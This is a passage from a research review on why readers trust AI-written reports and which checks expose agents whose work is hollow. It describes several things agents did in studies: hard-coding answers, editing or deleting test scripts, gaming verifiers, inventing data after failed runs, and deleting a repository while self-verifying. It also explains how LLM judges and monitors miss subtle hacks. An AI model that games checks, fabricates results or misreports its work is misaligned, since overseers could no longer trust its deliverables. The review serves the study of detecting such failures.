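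In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. They had published their analysis plan in advance. About 800 people saw the answers with links, and about 800 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised the score by 0.09 points.

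For seven of the searches, Li and Aral also made versions in which one link was broken or irrelevant. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The result for broken links is fairly solid because the data rule out all but a small drop. Only two searches had an irrelevant link, and that estimate is so imprecise that an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole gain. The altered answers kept their other, valid links, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when every citation is bad.

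One of Google's answers was wrong before the researchers changed anything. The search was about government policies to fight inflation, but the answer included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three searches, out of nine, for which links significantly raised trust.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from visitors to a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked their own questions and voted for the better of two answers from anonymous AI systems with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an LLM judge decided whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations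 that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

On the usual scale for this kind of model, both coefficients mean that an answer with clearly more citations than its rival would win about 57% of the time instead of 50%. Miroyan and colleagues emphasise that this is a correlation. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations. Many of the irrelevant citations were close to the subject, so a voter would have had to open the page to notice that a citation was irrelevant. A developer who trained a model on such votes would reward it almost equally for relevant and irrelevant citations.

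### How often people open the links

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it. By that generous standard, people checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

People rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew Research Center analysed nearly 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing. They clicked a source inside an AI summary about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed a summary and 15% of those that didn't.

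AI summaries probably caused only part of the difference in click rates between searches with and without them. When Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 searches, Google returned an AI summary for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People looking for a particular website nearly always click a result, and their searches mostly fall in the group without summaries, which raises that group's click rate.

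People have more reason to open a source when they are about to act on a report than when they want to know a film's running time. Nobody seems to have counted how often people open the links in agents' reports, but the court and consulting cases suggest that checking can be rare even when the stakes are high. Opposing lawyers apparently overlooked 21 invented quotations, and KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months.

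### Exact figures

An agent that writes "18.4%" instead of "about 18%" appears to have counted. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues on how people read such precision. Volunteers judged someone who gave a distance as 20.85 miles to be more confident than someone who said 21. In a price-guessing game, they preferred advice from people who suggested amounts like $63 over those who suggested $60.

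Precision seems to have a modest effect on how closely people follow advice. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 195 people followed advice more closely as it became more precise, though the relationship was not strong. People who followed the advice more also thought it was better. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that very precise anchors, the numbers that set a starting point for someone's estimate, can backfire with experts.

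Precision may also matter less when it comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the shop had paid for it. Half of them read that the price came from the retailer, and half that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops:

| Where the price came from | Estimated discount from $30 | Estimated discount from $29.75 |
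|---|---|---|
| The retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| A computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

When the price came from a retailer, people stayed much closer to the exact figure than to the round one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. When it came from a program, exactness made no significant difference. Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the rules of conversation. Listeners expect a person to give only as much detail as is justified and useful, so they assume that someone who says $29.75 has a reason for being exact. They don't assume this of a program, which prints whatever its calculation produces.

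A program wrote the agent's report, but it reads like a message from a colleague who chose each number. Its decimal places should persuade readers who treat the agent as a colleague, but not those who treat it as a calculator. Nobody seems to have tested whether exact figures persuade readers more than round ones in AI-written reports. The result for the computer program is also uncertain, because the experiment had about 28 people in each group and could have missed a moderate effect.

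### Equations, charts and code

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each person read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained an equation that made no sense there.

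| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

In Eriksson's experiment, people with scientific or technical degrees were not impressed by the equation, but most of the others were. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training give equations the benefit of the doubt because they can't judge them, but the experiment didn't test this. It was also a single online study with small groups.

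A more famous result about charts has not held up. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that a trivial graph made a drug advertisement more persuasive. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67% of participants believed the claim as text alone, and 97% believed it when a simple graph repeated it. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to replicate the finding four times with 623 people in all. Text with the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but only very slightly.

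No experiment seems to have tested whether people who can't program trust an analysis more when the code comes with it. Eriksson's results suggest that they might, since code is as opaque to them as the equation was to a sociologist. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could program and still accepted faulty programs, but they could also run tests, so they weren't just reacting to the sight of code.

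### How large the effects are

Standard deviations give a rough way to compare the experiments, although the studies differ too much for an exact ranking:

| Cue | Change it made | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One or five citations (Ding and colleagues) | About 0.4 points out of 10 | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| Links in a search answer (Li and Aral) | 0.09 points on a 7-point scale | About 0.07 |
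| Exact price from a retailer (Zhang and Schwarz) | $3.50 | 0.82 |
| Exact price from a program (Zhang and Schwarz) | Not significant | 0.1, in the opposite direction |
| Nonsense equation (Eriksson) | 4.7 points out of 100 | 0.22 |
| Chart (Dragicevic and Jansen) | No gain | None |

The effects of citations are small, and the largest comes from one of the smallest samples, which is a common sign of exaggeration. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, readers rated their trust at 7.73 out of 10 without any citations, so they already largely trusted a fluent answer. A reader who removes every link from a report to judge it neutrally might still trust it far too much.

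Small effects on ratings can still matter. A slight increase in trust may be enough to convince a manager who half believes a report, and the same effect applies to millions of answers a day. Real deliverables also combine several cues, such as links, decimals, a chart and a script. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effects of these cues add up, but five citations did hardly better than one, which suggests that they may not.

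### When a signal becomes cheap

Judging a report by cues such as precise figures was reasonable when people wrote the reports. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates people gave when they were unsure of the answer. More precise estimates tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people, and precision was a sign of accuracy even after accounting for how confident people said they were.

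References used to be informative for a similar reason. To cite 40 relevant sources, a person had to find them, which usually meant reading at least parts of them. Inventing 40 plausible sources also took time and could end a career, so careless writers mostly left references out.

A cue is informative only if careful and careless work differ in how often they have it:

odds that the work is careful, after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of careful work with the cue ÷ share of careless work with the cue)

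Suppose half the reports on a manager's desk are careful, and 90% of careful reports and 20% of careless ones link to their sources. Links are then 4.5 times as common in careful reports, so a report with links has an 82% chance of being careful. If agents write the reports, and 98% of careful ones and 95% of careless ones have links, links are only 1.03 times as common in careful reports. The chance falls to 51%, so the links are almost no evidence of care.

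Agents can now produce many of the cues readers trust, such as a reference, a second decimal place, an equation or a tidy script, about as easily as any other text. The study by Onweller and colleagues showed that nearly all of an agent's links can open while the linked pages support only about half of its sentences.

Readers could give such cues less weight, and there are some signs of scepticism towards AI. In a study by Li and Aral, people who saw a text presented as an ordinary search result trusted it 0.04 points more than people who were told that AI had written it. That gap is tiny and did not hold up in one of the researchers' stricter tests. Adding links to the AI version raised trust by about twice as much. Frequent users of AI search trusted it more than people who rarely used it, perhaps partly because people who trust it choose to use it more. Links affected both groups about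 equally, so there is no sign that experience teaches people to discount them.

The argument about easily produced signals rests more on reasoning than on direct measurement, because none of these experiments compared readers before and after agents could produce the cues easily. The signals were also imperfect before agents. Eriksson recalls the physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 got a deliberately nonsensical article into the journal *Social Text*. And some cues remain useful because a reader can check them in seconds, for example by searching the source for a quotation.

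### When readers do check

Citations can prompt people to look more closely. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw the same text without them. Ding and colleagues found that 59 of 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 who saw only one.

People also trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Answers with random citations that people checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, no higher than answers with no citations. This fits the idea that a bad citation stops raising trust once somebody looks at it, although people may also have checked because they already doubted the answer. However, people who had just checked a random citation trusted the next few answers as much as before.

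#### Warnings and highlights

To flag doubtful claims, Li and Aral highlighted statements in green where Google had found similar content and in orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, which was more than links raised it. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours.

Participants rated the whole answer rather than the marked sentences, so it is hard to say whether the highlights removed misplaced trust. Those who saw highlights spent about five seconds less on each answer and clicked less often than those who saw none. They seem to have become warier without checking more.

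General warnings had little effect on trust. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people information from an AI chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some also saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Both depended mainly on the attitudes they already held. Li and Aral found that explaining how AI search works and where it goes wrong had no average effect on trust. The explanation increased trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it also described Google's safeguards.

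One of Li and Aral's cues was a line, added to some answers, stating what percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful. They drew the percentage at random. People who saw a figure between 5% and 35% trusted the answer 0.21 points less than people who saw one between 65% and 95%.

An agent can probably admit uncertainty, for example by writing "between 9% and 14%", without making its reports less persuasive. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) offered numerical forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. Participants had money at stake and could follow the forecast or rely on their own. In all but one of the studies, they followed it at least slightly more often when it came with a range. But an agent can make up a range as easily as a single figure, and readers would probably find that persuasive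 too.

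## Which checks expose these failures

A check exposes hollow evidence if its result depends on whether the agent did the work. Running the invented script that prints "18.4%" doesn't show whether the agent calculated that figure, because the script prints it whatever is in the customer file. Changing 50 customers in the file from "left" to "stayed" and rerunning the script does, because a script that counted customers would print a new figure.

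A check must also accept good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that agents wrote to grade solutions to coding tasks. Some programs imposed conditions the task never set, such as limiting a fix to particular files. The agents tested these programs, but in eight of 16 cases they used only solutions that met the extra conditions, so the tests could not reveal the mistake.

Planting errors, as in mutation testing, can also test a checker. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes altering correct outputs and giving them to the paper's checker, which rejected all 9,260 numbers that fell outside the permitted tolerance. The paper cautions that planting only conspicuous errors makes a checker look more reliable than it is.

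### What each check catches

| Check | What it exposes | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean re-run | Missing files and packages, stale notebook output, figures from an older version | Typed results, random data with a fixed seed, a wrong method | Computing time and access to the data |
| Perturbation check | Typed results, ignored data, special-cased inputs | A wrong method that still responds to its inputs | A few minutes, if the reader can predict the effect |
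| Held-out or freshly written tests | Special-casing, weakened tests, features that work only alone | Shortcuts that also happen to work on the new cases | Writing good tests |
| Tracing a claim to its source | Misattributed numbers, unsupported citations, altered quotations | Correctly labelled results of a bad experiment | Minutes per claim |
| Comparison with the transcript | Checks never run, files never opened, invented data, unreported attempts | A check that ran but was too weak, a tampered transcript | Long logs, which usually need a program |
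| LLM judge | Crude cheating in short work, some of everything above | Subtle or well-excused shortcuts | Little money, but a person has to review the alarms |

Some deliverables need more than one of these checks. Re-running code can reproduce the right figures from the wrong method, as Shen and colleagues found, and reading the code can't show whether it produced the figures.

Checking the final files may not be enough either. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, describes agents that invented data in the required format after their simulations crashed or ran too slowly. In one task, the invented data was wrong by orders of magnitude, so a comparison with the published figures exposed it. Without published figures, the reader would need to check the transcript or rerun the code.

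*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents reproducing social-science results, used a language model to look for hard-coded statistics, meaning printed numbers that were not calculated from the data. The model could not rule out hard-coding in 42 of 335 runs, though some of these may only have been missing scripts. The 42 runs had slightly lower average grades than the others (2.55 against 3.03, where 3 is a C), so hard-coding did not seem to improve results, but the difference is too small to identify hard-coded runs by their grades.

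### Perturbation checks

A reader can test a result by changing something that should affect it, such as the number of lost customers, or something that shouldn't, such as the customers' names. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) makes the second kind of change to logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model is told about some trains and which ones go east, and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models only listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that tested the answer on the same trains accepted the list.

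The researchers then renamed the trains and cars but kept the colours and other properties. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, often submitted lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't trained this way, never submitted them. GPT-5-mini submitted no lists at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule that a hurried reader might accept, but the renaming exposed it.

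The experiment covers only one type of puzzle, but the method is easy to apply elsewhere. For example, shuffling the rows of a customer file should not change the loss rate calculated from it.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, used the first kind of change to find out where agents' correct answers come from. Three fairly small open models answered 135 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model attempted each question with the normal sources, with an extra source that stated the correct answer, and with the same extra source stating a wrong answer:

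| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The models were right 19 to 26 percentage points more often with the correct answer planted in the source than with the wrong one, so many of their answers depended on what was planted. About seven or eight points of that gap came from the wrong answer misleading models that would otherwise have done better. Planting the correct answer also hid a real difference in ability by erasing the larger Qwen model's five-point lead.

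Luo and Peng also tried to detect this dependence by tracing, using a program that looked for a single source matching both the question and the answer. When one source contained the whole answer, the program scored 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers split the answer across two sources, the models still followed it, but the score fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for another. A citation checker that looks for one supporting page could fail in the same way on a sentence that combines information from two pages.

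### EvilGenie

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three automatic ways to catch coding agents that cheat. They gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles, each in a folder with the tests and the script that runs them. The agents had ten minutes and could edit any file. The researchers held back 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

In nine ambiguous puzzles, the tests contradicted the task or accepted only one of several correct answers. The main comparison covered three agents, whose models have since been replaced by newer ones:

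| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear puzzles | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the tests, 145 clear puzzles | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution that exploits patterns, 145 clear puzzles | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, nine ambiguous puzzles | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A typical partial solution worked out small cases properly and printed 0 for large ones, because the answer is usually 0. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking.

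The held-out tests flagged 14 programs that had passed the visible tests. Seven were reward hacks, three were partial solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. According to the paper's tables, four more hacks passed every test and another three failed the visible tests. Three of the four that passed were on ambiguous puzzles. In the fourth case, Gemini had edited the test script, but its program was correct.

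Monitoring file edits exposed misconduct in that case and in five where Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed. All of these programs were correct, so the check found no faulty code on this benchmark.

The LLM judges saw only the puzzle and the finished program. On the clear puzzles, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous puzzles, every judge missed at least two hacks. The hacks GPT-5 missed were programs that matched a faulty test. GPT-5 could not see that test, so it judged them to be honest errors. The held-out tests added little to GPT-5's verdicts. When a program failed only the held-out tests and GPT-5 judged it honest, GPT-5 was always right.

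The evidence is thin for Gabor and colleagues' claim that the judges are highly effective in clear cases. The judge comparison included only about four hacks on clear puzzles, so a perfect record means catching about four. People also reviewed only 27 submissions, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them. A hack that every method missed would therefore probably have counted as honest work.

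### Why judges did worse on TRACE

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well judges detect cheating in TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The agent behaves honestly in 249 of them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

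The paper's introduction calls the 63% the share of hacks detected, but it is a macro F1 score, which averages how well a judge identifies hacked transcripts and honest ones. With TRACE's overall mix of hacked and honest transcripts, a judge would score 63% if it caught 35% of the hacks with no false alarms, or if it caught 63% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 37% of the honest transcripts. The score therefore can't be compared directly with EvilGenie's error counts.

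The tasks also differ. A judge in EvilGenie compares one short program with one puzzle, while a judge in TRACE reads a transcript that averages 26 messages. TRACE also covers 54 kinds of hack, including padding the code with comments. Judges were good at spotting tampering with tests but poor at spotting hacks that required them to understand what the user wanted.

Harder material probably explains much of the gap. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the same two judges caught most of the cheating on short puzzles from LiveCodeBench, the source of EvilGenie's puzzles, but only about half on larger software projects. An agent's typical deliverable is more like the larger projects. TRACE may still exaggerate the problem, because real agents aren't told to cheat subtly.

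Judges on TRACE often believed what users and agents said in the transcript. They tended to excuse a shortcut if the user accepted the result or the agent openly described what it had done. A judge may therefore do better if it sees only the original request and the deliverable, not the agent's explanation.

### When a rule works better than a judge

If a reader can state a claim as an exact rule, an ordinary program can test it. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces ARATest, which turns claims such as "A beats B on these four datasets" into tests. ARATest found all 553 errors planted in tables from research papers and raised no false alarms on 19 sound cases. An LLM judge with the same evidence found 342 of the errors, and one with a calculator found 319. Both judges took nine to ten times as long as ARATest.

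A rule for checking a claim must match the claim exactly. In one paper, a measure performs better than another on four datasets but worse on a fifth, which the claim explicitly excludes. A rule that covered all five would wrongly reject the claim.

Most claims don't fit such rules. Of 243 claims from 33 papers, the researchers could express only 54 as tests and link them to evidence. ARATest gave a verdict on 40 of these and marked eight as contradicting the evidence. Two were errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, and four were mistakes introduced when software converted the papers into the format ARATest needs.

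### Who should check, and when

An agent judges its work less accurately in the conversation where it did that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own bug fixes. Ratings made in a new conversation separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.89 when the model rated a fix in the same reply that contained it, and 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. The models were lenient mostly toward broken fixes. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, so using a new conversation seems to matter more than hiding who wrote the code.

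*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 ways to add checking to coding agents, using seven models and two sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done at a command line, and SWE-bench Verified of bug fixes. The table gives the range of average gains for each group of designs, in percentage points of tasks solved:

| When the check happens | Who checks | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost compared with no added check |
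|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | The agent | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | The agent | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| A request to recheck at the end | The agent | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Review before acceptance | A separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The critic was a cheap model that started in a fresh conversation. In two of the four designs it also received a record of the agent's run, which helped on Terminal-Bench but had mixed results on SWE-bench. It could run the deliverable but not change it, and it sent its findings back to the agent for repair. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in log files, tested it and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the internet address. The pattern missed the date,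 and the agent fixed the pattern.

Self-checking sometimes did harm. One agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This also removed part of the deployment set-up, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions.

In all four designs, the critic was a different model working in a fresh conversation, so the experiment can't show which of the two differences mattered more. The researchers chose tasks that left room for improvement, and they measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether it reported honestly. Even with the best design, the agents failed about 35% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

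The person who delegates the job should choose the decisive check before the work starts. He et al. have the research agent record how it will test each claim before it enters results, so it can't adjust the test to fit them. For the shop, this could mean setting aside one month of sales data that the agent never sees. Quick checks can run after each change, and a separate critic can review the finished work. The person can then trace the headline figure and change an input.

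### When agents learn the check

SpecBench showed that agents optimize for the tests they can see. A held-out test becomes a visible one once the agent receives its results and can revise the work, so the reader needs new cases for the next round.

Training a model against a weak check can teach it to exploit that check. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the train puzzles. The copy whose checker accepted lists of train names learned to submit them, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not. This is encouraging, but renaming closes one loophole in one kind of puzzle, and a model could still learn to exploit others.

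### When two judges agree

A second LLM judge adds less than it seems to. On TRACE, the three best judges, from different companies, gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, about as often as a single judge agreed with itself across repeated runs (90.1%). Some of the agreement between the three judges is shared error, because they all missed many of the same subtle hacks.

In *BAITBENCH*, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. In the 23 where both judges agreed and the human label was clear, the human label contradicted the judges five times. The researchers who built the number checker found a better combination, a program and a language model that make different mistakes.

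Exposing a wrong method that looks reasonable, such as the climate agent's water balance without the land weighting, takes someone who knows the subject or an independent calculation. No number of judges or re-runs will reliably expose it.

### Spending human attention

Automatic checks are most useful for deciding what a person should read. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR in which an agent cheated in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). METR's automatic detection missed one in six cases of cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, 23 of 1,000 deliverables would involve cheating, and the detector would flag 64, 19 of them correctly.

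At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged deliverables would take a person about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and a reviewer who gets used to false alarms may dismiss a real one. Four hacks would also reach users unreviewed, so the few most important deliverables deserve a human check even when they aren't flagged.
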